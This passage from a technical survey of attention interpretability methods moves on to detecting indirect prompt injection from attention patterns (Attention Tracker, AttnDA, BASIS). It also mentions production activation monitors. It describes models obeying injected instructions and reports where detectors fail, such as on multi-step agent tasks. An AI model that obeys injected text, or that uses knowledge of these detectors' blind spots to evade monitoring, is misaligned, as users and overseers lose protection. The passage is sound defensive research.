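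2. Write the stream vector at $i$ as a sum of the outputs of all earlier components, namely the embedding, the heads and the MLPs.
3. Project each output onto each direction $u_k$. Every combination of one component and one direction is a candidate signal. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 118 earlier components and 64 directions, and so 7,552 candidates.
4. Score each candidate by its effect on the attention weight, using the integrated gradients described earlier. Remove the highest-scoring candidate, recompute the softmax, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that ACC++ reports.

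The threshold is $k/n$, with $k$ between 1.5 and 2.5, so a head counts as attending to a token only if it gives that token clearly more than an equal share. With 20 tokens and $k = 2.5$, the threshold is 0.125. Suppose one key has a score of 5 and the others have 0, so its attention weight is 0.89. Four signals contribute 2.5, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.3 to that score. Removing the first lowers the weight to 0.39. Removing the second as well lowers it to 0.11, which is below the threshold, so the procedure stops and reports those two signals.

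On the key side, the steps use $v_k$, and each removal deletes a component's output along $v_k$ from every key position at once. This accounts for signals that increase attention to a token by lowering the scores of competing tokens.

To build a circuit, Franco and colleagues start from the components that directly raise the right answer's logit. They explain each head's attention in this way, then do the same for the heads that wrote the signals. The method needs only one run of the model per prompt and no second prompt to patch from.

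On the IOI task, the circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. (A component can appear as several nodes if it acts at several tokens.)

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

A smaller circuit is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, and its size depends on the threshold. More reassuringly, when Franco and colleagues removed or boosted the reported signals, task performance changed much more than when they did the same to random signals. These interventions hardly changed the stream vectors, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 before and after.

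If an MLP writes an important signal, ACC++ reports it but doesn't trace what made the MLP write it. The greedy search also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set of signals.

### How many of the signals have a meaning

Most ACC++ signals use only one singular direction. To label them, Franco and colleagues pair each query-side direction with its strongest key-side match, or the reverse, and search ordinary text for pairs of tokens that contain both. One language model drafts a short description from the top 40 examples, and a second checks whether the description fits each of 20 top examples and 20 random ones.

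A signal counts as interpretable if the judge accepts the description significantly more often for the top examples. Of the signals from 100 IOI prompts, 63% were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

A description can pass this test by being only somewhat better than chance. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 in the three models, where guessing gives 0.5. Features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.76 on a similar test. The result for Gemma is worrying because it is the largest of the three models and the closest to those people use. But a signal can fail because the description is poor or because the direction mixes several features, and the test can't distinguish these two causes.

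### One task, several circuits

Since ACC++ needs only one prompt, it can show how a circuit varies between prompts. Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with 15 wordings, each with the names in both orders, and grouped the circuits by how many connections and directions they shared.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they grouped by wording. For example, "commuting to the station" adds a "to" before the final one, and the circuit for prompts with that phrase has an extra head that acts on the repeated "to". Gemma-2 2B followed neither pattern clearly. The averaged circuit that Wang and colleagues found for GPT-2 small doesn't show this kind of variation.

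The same head can also perform the same task using different signals. One of GPT-2's name movers received query-side signals that pointed in partly opposite directions depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the final "to", which makes the name mover attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, this signal can't identify it, and the descriptions become much vaguer, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

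The clear half of this account fits what Ge and colleagues and Kissane and colleagues found about "and" using trained dictionaries, which is a quite different approach. Neither approach clearly explains the case where the right name comes first.

Franco and colleagues then translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. In the multilingual model mGPT and in Gemma-2 2B, the circuits for all four languages contained mostly the same heads and MLPs, but the signals between them often differed. Circuits in mGPT grouped first by name order and then by language, while those in Gemma grouped by language.

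More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit similarity and closeness in the language family tree was 0.88 in mGPT and 0.84 in Gemma. But the comparison included only six pairs of languages. Three of the four languages are Romance languages, so much of the correlation may just reflect the difference between English and the others. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

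### Contrastive covariance

Instead of searching for unknown directions, a researcher can start with a property and ask which directions a head uses to match it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues do this in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They collect a head's queries together with two kinds of key. Positive keys match the query on the chosen property and negative keys don't, and everything else should be the same on average. They then compute

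$$C^{+} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] \qquad C^{-} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,] \qquad \Delta C = C^{+} - C^{-}$$

Each is a square matrix with as many rows as the head has dimensions. An entry shows how strongly one coordinate of the query goes together with one coordinate of the key. (They use "covariance" loosely, since they don't subtract the means.)

For example, suppose queries and keys have two coordinates, each 1 or −1. The first holds the chosen property. The second holds some other property, on which query and key agree 70% of the time in both groups. Then

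$$C^{+} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad C^{-} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The other property cancels, and what remains has rank 1 and points along the first coordinate on both sides.

In general, Lee and colleagues apply an SVD to $\Delta C$ and set the rank to the number of singular values needed to capture 99% of its squared Frobenius norm. The corresponding singular vectors give the query-side and key-side directions for the property.

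The matrix also has a direct link to the score. Since $q^\top k$ is the sum of the diagonal entries (the trace) of $q\,k^\top$,

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{no match}] = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The trace can be zero even when $\Delta C$ is large. This happens if the query and key carry the property along perpendicular directions, so that the two vary together without raising the score. Finding a direction in $\Delta C$ therefore doesn't prove that the head uses it, and testing that requires an intervention.

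### A retrieval task with known answers

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a task where they knew the right answer. They trained single heads to search 16 items. Each item had a label and two hidden properties, and a selector had the same two properties in a different encoding. The head had to find the item that matched the selector and return that item's label.

The method recovered the rank of each property as long as the two together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. In a 16-dimensional head where one property consisted of three yes-or-no values, queries and keys clustered together at the eight corners of a cube along the recovered directions. Swapping the key coordinates for both properties between two items moved all the attention from one item to the other. Swapping random directions had a much smaller effect.

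When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head packed them into overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the right ranks. Even with plenty of dimensions, a head could split a property into independent parts and match each part separately. The method returns directions for whatever property the researcher defined, which may not be the unit the model uses.

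### Categories and binding in language models

Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out the list items in a given category. They tried five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), and the contrast for each had rank 1. Swapping the keys' coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional space moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal far more than swapping five random dimensions did. The swap didn't move all of the attention, so these heads must also use something else.

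Lee and colleagues also studied binding, using prompts that put nine items in labelled boxes and then asked which box held one of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a model can answer by the position of the pair or by the identity of the item asked about. Lee and colleagues found separate sets of directions for position and identity in individual heads. The position set usually had rank 2 or 3, and the identity set usually had rank 9 or 10. Changing either set shifted some of the attention to another box, and changing both shifted most of it.

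The directions also split the score. Lee and colleagues divide the query into a part for position, a part for identity and a remainder:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\big(q_{\text{pos}}^\top k_j + q_{\text{id}}^\top k_j + q_{\text{rest}}^\top k_j\big)$$

In one worked example, identity contributed more than position, and part of the score remained unexplained. Splitting the score also revealed small mistakes that the softmax tends to hide, such as the position part adding to the score of a wrong box.

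The size of the remainder is hard to interpret, because any part of it that all keys share cancels in the softmax. The swaps better indicate how much of the attention the two properties explain. The split also depends on the order of the steps. Lee and colleagues remove position first, so any overlap between the two sets of directions counts towards position.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Singular vectors | ACC++ | Contrastive covariance |
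|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The features a head matches are close to perpendicular | The same, plus a threshold for what counts as attending | The researcher can name a property and vary it alone |
| Cost | One decomposition per head, and a run to see which terms matter | One run per prompt, plus the search at each head | Thousands of purpose-built prompts |
| What would count against it | If randomly rotated directions concentrated the score just as well | If removing random signals changed behaviour just as much | If swapping random directions moved just as much attention |

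ACC++ suits a researcher who has one puzzling prompt and no idea what the head is matching. It may return a direction that nobody can name, and in Gemma-2 2B it usually does. Contrastive covariance requires the researcher to name a property first, so it can't discover one that nobody thought to test. If the positive and negative keys also differ in some other way, the method will wrongly attribute that difference to the named property.

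The ranks found with contrastive covariance are also less reliable than they look. Remixing a head's coordinates can change how many singular values of $\Delta C$ make up 99% of its size, even though it changes no scores. It doesn't change the singular vectors of $W_{QK}$.

None of the tests in the table shows that a singular direction represents a single feature. Contrastive covariance could help test this, because it finds the directions for a known property without assuming that different properties are perpendicular. One could map the fruit and animal directions back into the residual stream and check whether each lines up with one singular vector of the head or is spread over many.

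## Rebuilding attention from simpler parts

Singular vectors and contrastive covariances describe the query-key computation of the original trained head. Another approach is to train a simpler substitute for part of the attention layer and interpret that instead. The substitute is trained to reproduce a target such as the attention pattern, the layer's output or the model's predictions. A close match doesn't guarantee that the substitute works the same way as the original.

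### Learning query and key features together

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a post from the winter 2023–24 cohort of the MATS research training programme, describes an attempt to decompose query-key computation in three layers of GPT-2 small. Ordinary sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to queries and keys because they don't show which query features matter to which key features, and they use capacity on differences that the softmax makes negligible. Suppose a head's scores for three tokens are 10, 0 and −5. Raising the last score to 0 changes that token's weight from about 0.0000003 to about 0.00005, which makes no practical difference, but a loss based on scores would count it as an error of 5 points.

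The researchers therefore trained two dictionaries of 2,400 features each, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the attention patterns of all 12 heads in a layer. Leaving out the weighting of the terms, the loss was

$$D(A,\hat A_{\hat q\hat k}) + D(A,\hat A_{\hat q k}) + D(A,\hat A_{q\hat k}) + \text{a penalty on active features}$$

$A$ is the real pattern and $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The subscripts show which queries and keys produced the approximate pattern, and a hat marks the reconstructed ones. The second and third terms pair each reconstruction with the model's real keys or queries. Without these terms, the two dictionaries could learn remixed coordinates together, since remixing leaves every score unchanged.

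The dictionaries give a table with one entry for each query feature, key feature and head, or about 69 million entries per layer. In a second stage, the researchers trained a mask $m$ over this table $M$, so that a head's score became

$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_{p,q} a_p\, m_{pq} M_{pq}\, a'_q$$

where $a_p$ and $a'_q$ are the activations of the query and key features. The loss was again the KL divergence, with a penalty on the mask. Because this stage uses real text, it can discard pairs of features that never occur together, which a table made from weights alone can't do.

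The mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 entries per layer, less than 0.1% of the total. This figure overstates the mask's selectivity, because 80% to 95% of the features had stopped firing altogether and removing their entries had no effect. Among the live features, the mask removed 80% to 90% of pairs. The reconstructed patterns preserved almost all of the model's performance compared with erasing the patterns, but according to the post, erasing them doesn't hurt this model much.

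Some of the surviving pairs make sense, such as one that links months to numbers that might be the day. On the indirect object task, a name mover head and a head that suppresses names had the same strongest pair, whose key feature fires on names. Other query features also matched this key feature, including one that fires on titles that come before names. The name mover head attended to names more strongly with some of these query features than with others. The post suggests that the apparently redundant name movers may specialise in different reasons for looking up a name.

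The dictionaries also contained a query feature that fires on a large share of tokens and matches a key feature found only on the start-of-text marker. So the first-token sink in GPT-2 may depend partly on the query's content. This could help explain why nearly half the sink remains when Ran-Milo and colleagues remove the query biases, though nobody has tested the connection.

Many other features and pairs were hard to interpret, and the researchers suspected poor training was the cause. They hadn't tried the method on other models. The mask also has to start from the full table, which grows with the product of the two dictionary sizes.

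### One key feature for each query feature

Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the table altogether. In their method, QK diagonalisation, each query feature interacts with exactly one key feature:

$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_f a_f(q_i)\, b_f(k_j)$$

Here $a_f$ and $b_f$ are the activations of the query and key sides of feature $f$. In a table of interactions, every entry off the diagonal would be zero, hence the name. They trained the features to minimise the squared error between the resulting attention pattern and the real one, with penalties on each side's activation and on the product of the two activations.

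These are the rank-1 pieces described earlier, which reproduced real heads poorly. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of their effect. Jermyn and colleagues were aiming for a normalised error of about 0.25 or less. When they trained on all the heads in a layer at once, the remaining features stayed active but cancelled out, with half raising scores and half lowering them.

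The induction features often did more than match a repeated token; one, for example, worked on syllables that start with C or K. But induction also suits this design best, because each feature can handle one kind of token and stay inactive on the rest. The dominance of induction may therefore reflect the design as much as the heads.

Jermyn and colleagues then turned to high-rank features, in which each side is a short vector and the two sides interact through a dot product. Such features can match more complex behaviour, but explaining them poses the original problem again on a smaller scale. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues instead used QK attribution, which keeps the head's own query-key matrix and explains its scores with features learned from the residual stream.

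### Replacing the layer with many small heads

Jermyn and colleagues had started with something more ambitious: a layer of many simple heads, trained to give the same output as a real attention layer. They wanted one head for each behaviour, so they penalised each head by

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. To see why this works, take $\beta = 0.75$ and two unrelated phrase rules, each of which needs one matching direction and one copying direction of strength 1. Put both rules in one head and the penalty is $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} \approx 2.8$, whereas two separate heads cost only 2. Now take an induction head that matches along four directions and copies along four. As a single head it costs $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$. Splitting the copying among four heads, each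 with the full matching circuit, would cost $4 \times 4^{0.75} \approx 11.3$. The penalty therefore separates independent rules but keeps induction together.

The trained layer contained some heads for single phrases and some that seemed to do induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't solve the training problems and moved on to smaller questions.

He and colleagues got a similar idea to work with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, or units. Each unit copies a single number from each position:

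$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; w_v^\top x_j$$

and writes it along a fixed direction. Only the units with the largest $z_i$ stay active at each token. The training loss is the error in the layer's output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate query-key circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |

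In an automated test on Pythia, the units were about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. Of 24 comparisons, Lorsa did better in six, worse in three, and tied in the other 15. One Pythia unit performs induction only for the word "you", and its behaviour is split almost equally between two of the original heads. In Llama, He and colleagues found three units that together identify the first number in "36+62=" as 36. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8.

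The query-key side is still hard to interpret. He and colleagues wanted both matching and copying to be one-dimensional, but performance dropped when they cut the query-key dimensions. They kept those dimensions at full size and saved parameters by sharing each query-key circuit among a group of 64 units in Pythia or 128 in Llama. Units in a group therefore have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they copy. He and colleagues sometimes found no common theme within a group, and they acknowledge that the sharing raises doubts about whether each unit can be understood separately.

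The plots of individual units can hide this problem because they show the products $A_{ij}\, w_v^\top x_j$, not the attention weights. Suppose a unit attends equally to two tokens whose values are 2 and 0. The plot shows contributions of 1 and 0, so the unit appears to attend only to the first token, even though the difference comes entirely from the values it copies.

Training on the output also doesn't force Lorsa to attend where the original heads attend. He et al. found that its query-key circuits don't simply copy the original ones, so an explanation of a unit's attention may not carry over to the original model. In early attempts, they also failed to find units that feed another unit's queries or keys, which is how induction heads get information from earlier heads.

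The same group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone make attribution graphs from the complete replacement model for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs include attention units as a separate kind of node and can show which unit moved a piece of information and from where. But the formula for $z_i$ is linear only when the attention weight $A_{ij}$ is held fixed, so explaining that weight still requires a separate analysis of the unit's queries and keys.

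### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition takes apart the weights instead of training a new layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere applied a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c w_c\, r_c^\top + \Delta$$

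where component $c$ reads along direction $r_c$ and writes along $w_c$, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder.

Countless sums of this kind give the same matrix. VPD searches for one in which the model needs only a few components at each token. A second network estimates each component's importance at each token, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the unimportant components in many combinations and penalises any change in the model's predictions. It also penalises marking many components as important, or marking any one component as important too often.

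Some of the combinations are random, and an adversarial search picks others to do as much damage as possible. Suppose two components add 5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant components together would not detect their effects. Removing only one shifts the score by 5, and the search can find that case.

Multiplying the query components by the key components splits a head's query-key matrix into pairs. Leaving out the remainders,

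$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,c'} r_c\,\big(w_c^{h\top} w_{c'}^{h}\big)\, r_{c'}^\top$$

where $c$ runs over query components, $c'$ runs over key components, and $w^h$ is the part of the write direction that belongs to head $h$. The model uses rotary position encoding, so each pair's contribution to the score also depends on distance:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,(r_c^\top x_i)\;\big(w_c^{h\top} R_{j-i}\, w_{c'}^{h}\big)\;(r_{c'}^\top x_j)$$

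The first and last factors measure how strongly each component responds to its token, and the middle factor measures how well the two components match at the distance between those tokens. All heads in a layer share the same read directions, so one pair can act in several heads at once.

In the model's second attention layer, only 15 query components and 48 key components stayed in use, which gives 720 pairs per head. The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B described earlier gave 268 million pairs, though for a much larger model. Giving VPD up to four times as many components didn't increase the number it used, so it seems to avoid the feature splitting that can reorder a QK attribution.

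The researchers examined four of these pairs.

| Query component | Key component | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every token | Nearly every token | Attends to the last few tokens, in most heads |
| Nearly every token | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words | Attends to earlier boundaries, at different ranges in different heads |
| "is", "was", "seems" and similar verbs | "it" | Finds an "it" before the verb, mainly in one head |
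| "is", "was", "seems" and similar verbs | "there", "here" or "it" | Finds the start of phrases such as "there is", mainly in the same head |

The first pair explains the layer's previous-token behaviour. Its components are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so their activations carry little information about the text, and the pair's contribution depends mostly on distance. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token and would normally be called *the* previous-token head. But the pair similarly favours short distances in other heads.

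Two tests support this account. Deleting the query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. No other query component had that effect when deleted, and most changed average attention very little. Subtracting only this pair's contribution from the scores made attention to recent tokens collapse in every head that had much of it. The second test is better because the first also removes the contribution of the syntax-boundary pair, which uses the same query component.

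The evidence for the syntax-boundary pair is weaker. Its key component is important on 16% of tokens, and the match is strongest further back in the text. In example prompts, the pair contributes clearly to most heads' attention to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks, but the researchers don't report deleting the pair.

The closest causal evidence comes from the prompt "< u , v", after which the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. The key components of the first two pairs are both active at "<", and both belong to the circuit that VPD finds for this prediction. When the researchers removed everything the layer's attention wrote at "v", the probability fell to 0.015. However, this removed all the information the layer moved there, not only what the boundary pair helped to fetch.

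The pairs for "it" and "there" show why a component can respond strongly without mattering. The query component responds to most of these verbs, but is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before them, because it has little effect on attention without a matching key. The match is also crude, so a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### How much of the model the components explain

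Keeping only the components marked as important at each token raised the small model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also failed under a longer adversarial search. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps but 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant components still strongly affect the predictions.

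The researchers argue that a decomposition needn't survive every possible attack, since nobody may ever want to remove the combinations of parts that an attack removes. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

Their test does expose a general weakness of small circuits. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. A circuit of six components raises this to 0.895 and is easy to interpret. It carries the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and separately detects that a verb like "lost" may take an object. But when the adversary partly restores components outside the circuit, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six components can produce the answer, but in the full model many others suppress competing predictions. A circuit of 150 components kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of attack, but nobody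 has explained the whole circuit.

In this example, the query and key components that move information in the last layer fire on almost every token. The model therefore attends to "princess" simply because it comes just before "lost", so attention is less informative here than the circuit might suggest.

### GPT-2's name circuit in weight components

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tied each weight component to a feature of the model's activations. Their method, ASPD, learns a sparse code $s$ for the residual stream and uses the same code to switch weight components on and off. Its two main losses are

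$$\Big\lVert Wx - \sum_{c:\,s_c>0} w_c\,(r_c^\top x)\Big\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big\lVert x_{\text{stream}} - d(s)\big\rVert^2$$

The first requires the active components to reproduce the output of the weight matrix, and the second requires the code to reconstruct the stream through a decoder $d$. VPD gets its training signal from the model's final predictions, which may be many layers away, while ASPD gets it at the matrix itself.

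Cao and colleagues compared the methods by showing a language model five passages, four on which a component fires and one on which it doesn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.20 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.22 in Qwen-3-8B, while ASPD scored 0.62 and 0.57. VPD's near-chance scores are a serious problem for using it on larger models, though each comparison covered only one weight matrix, and VPD was designed to decompose a whole model. None of those matrices was a query or key matrix, so the result also doesn't show that ASPD makes attention scores readable in models of that size.

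The evidence for attention comes from GPT-2 small. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 of its weight matrices and studied one indirect object prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues had not explained why the S-inhibition heads attend from the last word to the second "John". In one of these heads, Cao and colleagues found a query component that responds to prepositions and a key component that responds to names and pronouns, especially repeated ones. Deleting both components from the weights removed much of the head's attention to the second "John".

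This fits the original study, in which earlier heads affected the S-inhibition heads' attention mainly through the keys. A query for "preposition" requires little more than the current word. The key must encode that John has appeared before, and Cao and colleagues traced that information to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

Their account of the induction head is less complete. Its main pair of components matches "name" in the query with "token that follows a name" in the key, and deleting both removed the induction pattern. But "and" follows "Mary" just as "went" follows "John", so the pair as described doesn't explain why the second "John" attends to "went" and not to "and". Cao and colleagues concede that they found no component for "token after John". Their account of a name mover head has the same gap, since the head's main key component is for names in general.

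Deleting a query component and a key component also removes every other match that either one takes part in. A drop in attention therefore shows that the two components matter, but not how much of the drop comes from their match. Goodfire's researchers avoided this problem in the previous-token case by subtracting only the match's contribution.

### Rules and sparser models

Features and components still need labels, which usually come from someone reading examples. Friedman and colleagues proposed extracting explicit rules from attention layers. One rule might be that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". An absence rule adds an exception, such as "Montreal" preventing this. Competition in the softmax can produce such exceptions because one word can take attention away from another without contributing anything itself.

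For GPT-2 small, they found that about 100 rules of the first kind per feature described most attention-output features well. In the first layer, more than a quarter of features already had absence rules. Someone who reads only the passages where a feature fires will tend to miss these rules, because the word that stops the feature from firing appears in other passages. A hundred rules is a long description of one feature, and GPT-2 small is an early language model.

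A more drastic option is to change the model. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes further training that makes an existing model's attention orders of magnitude sparser. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then takes 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs. There are fewer attention scores to explain, but each is still a dot product of two high-dimensional vectors. Any explanation also describes the retrained model rather than the original, and the retraining may have replaced some of the original's mechanisms.

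In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with most of their weights fixed at zero. One of these models has to close a string in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, an early layer computes one number for whether it is a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value, and its query stays roughly constant. One can read the entire computation, including why the head attends to the opening mark.

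This is the clearest query-key explanation in any of these studies, but it comes from the model least like the ones people use. Making the weights sparser reduces capability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The task is also simple for the QK circuit, since the head only has to find a quotation mark.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

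On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would prioritise safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months over fully explaining neural networks. Lindsey had edited the report on QK diagonalisation and co-written the paper on QK attribution. The update says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools for this translation are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

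The attention research gives some support to that judgement. Anthropic's diagonalisation never matched real heads closely, Lorsa kept its query-key circuits at full size, and VPD's most thorough results come from a model with 67 million parameters. Only months earlier, Luger and colleagues had hoped for a full explanation of even one high-rank head. That work now seems likely to wait, at least at Anthropic. QK attribution can still help with narrower questions, such as why a model attended to one sentence in a document.

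Translating activity into text won't answer that question by itself. A description of the vector at one position might show that it contains an instruction, but explaining why a head attended to that position also requires the query, the key and the scores of the competing tokens. A monitor may not need that explanation if the activity at the later position already shows that the model is about to follow the wrong instruction.

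## Whether instruction following and prompt injection depend on attention

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and a line on the page tells it to send an email instead. This is an indirect prompt injection, and the model should treat the line as part of the page and not obey it. In one sense all instruction following depends on attention, because only attention moves information between positions. It's harder to say whether a model obeys the wrong instruction because its heads attend to the wrong place, or because of what they copy and how later layers use it.

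Measuring attention during a prompt injection gives the weakest evidence about whether instruction following depends on attention, since the two could change together without one causing the other. Experiments that change the attention give stronger evidence. Explaining which features made a head attend to the injected text would give stronger evidence still.

### The distraction effect

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured where heads attend from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. In Llama 3 8B, some heads attended strongly to the user's instruction when the data was clean, but shifted some of that attention to an injected instruction when the data contained one. This shift, which they call the distraction effect, was larger for the types of attack that succeeded more often.

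Their detector sums a head's attention to the user's instruction $I$ and averages the sums over a set $H$ of selected heads. The result is the focus score:

$$a^{l,h}(I) = \sum_{j \in I} A^{l,h}_j \qquad\qquad FS = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H} a^{l,h}(I)$$

Here $A^{l,h}_j$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ puts on token $j$ from the last prompt token. A low score signals an injection. To select the heads, Hung and colleagues ran the model on 30 generated sentences, with and without a simple injected instruction, and kept a head if

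$$(\mu_N - k\,\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + k\,\sigma_A) > 0$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $a^{l,h}(I)$ on normal ($N$) and attacked ($A$) inputs. They set $k$ to 4, which is strict. A head whose mean falls from 0.60 to 0.20 passes if both standard deviations are 0.04 (0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08) but fails if both are 0.06 (0.36 − 0.44 = −0.08). Only 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B passed, or about three out of 1,024.

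The detector's results are given as AUROC, the probability that it gives a random attacked input a more suspicious score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the detector scored at least 0.99 on one benchmark and at least 0.97 on another. Averaging over all of Llama 3's heads instead of the selected few lowered the detector's score on the second benchmark from 0.99 to 0.82, so the useful signal is concentrated in a few heads.

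These are excellent results for a detector, but they provide little evidence about whether attention causes the model to follow the injected instruction. The attacked inputs contain an extra instruction, and a head might attend to it whether or not the model obeys it. A head in a middle layer might also attend to the injected instruction because earlier layers have already selected it as the task.

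### The reanalysis of October 2026

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on agents, which call tools and read what the tools return. They noticed that the released code computes a different focus score from the one in the original paper. For each head, it takes the instruction's share of the attention that goes to the instruction $I$ and the data $D$ together:

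$$FS^{l,h} = \frac{a^{l,h}(I)}{a^{l,h}(I) + a^{l,h}(D)}$$

The two versions treat attention sinks differently. Suppose a head puts 0.4 of its attention on the instruction, 0.2 on the data and 0.4 on a sink. If the sink's share rises to 0.7 and the other two halve, the original score falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which looks like distraction. The ratio of instruction attention to combined instruction and data attention stays at 0.67. Kawasaki and Lee used the ratio, and also fixed a bug that had misplaced the boundaries between instruction and data in some models.

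They proposed a replacement called AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one its own weight. Apart from a small correction for stability, the weight is

$$w_{l,h} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_N}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

where the means and variances are now those of the ratio. The table gives the average AUROC over the same five models.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, heads selected on generated sentences | Attention Tracker, heads selected on similar data | AttnDA, trained on similar data |
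|---|---|---|---|
| Short single prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Tool outputs (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Multi-step agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker does little better than guessing, even with heads selected on AgentDojo itself. It assumes that useful heads attend less to the user's instruction under attack, so it discards every head that attends more. In Qwen2 1.5B, 41.7% of heads attended more on AgentDojo, and these heads held 27.1% of AttnDA's total squared weight. On the other datasets, such heads held at most 3.6% of that weight.

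Kawasaki and Lee attribute the failure to long, structured tool outputs, which seems plausible. An agent asked to pay a bill has to read the bill, so its heads should attend to the data whether or not it contains an injection. A low focus score would then not indicate an injection.

The AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, from banking and workplace chat, and the sign was unstable for about a quarter of the heads when the training data was resampled. The researchers therefore don't interpret individual heads. AttnDA also generalized poorly to AgentDojo, scoring only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on any of the other three datasets. The distraction effect looks real on short prompts, but it doesn't occur with every injection.

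A model can ignore an injected instruction, so *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) predicts separately whether the data contains one and whether the model will follow it. It computes nearly the same ratio for every head and trains a sparse linear classifier on these ratios for each prediction. The system rejects an input only if both predictions are yes. Across four tasks and six open models, the paper reports near-perfect detection and far fewer rejections of inputs that the model would have handled correctly.

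The second classifier is more directly relevant to whether attention causes injections to succeed, because it has to separate injections that work from those that don't. If attention before the first word of the answer predicts which injections work, it is at least closely tied to the outcome. But earlier layers could still have determined both the attention and the outcome.

### Raising attention to the instruction

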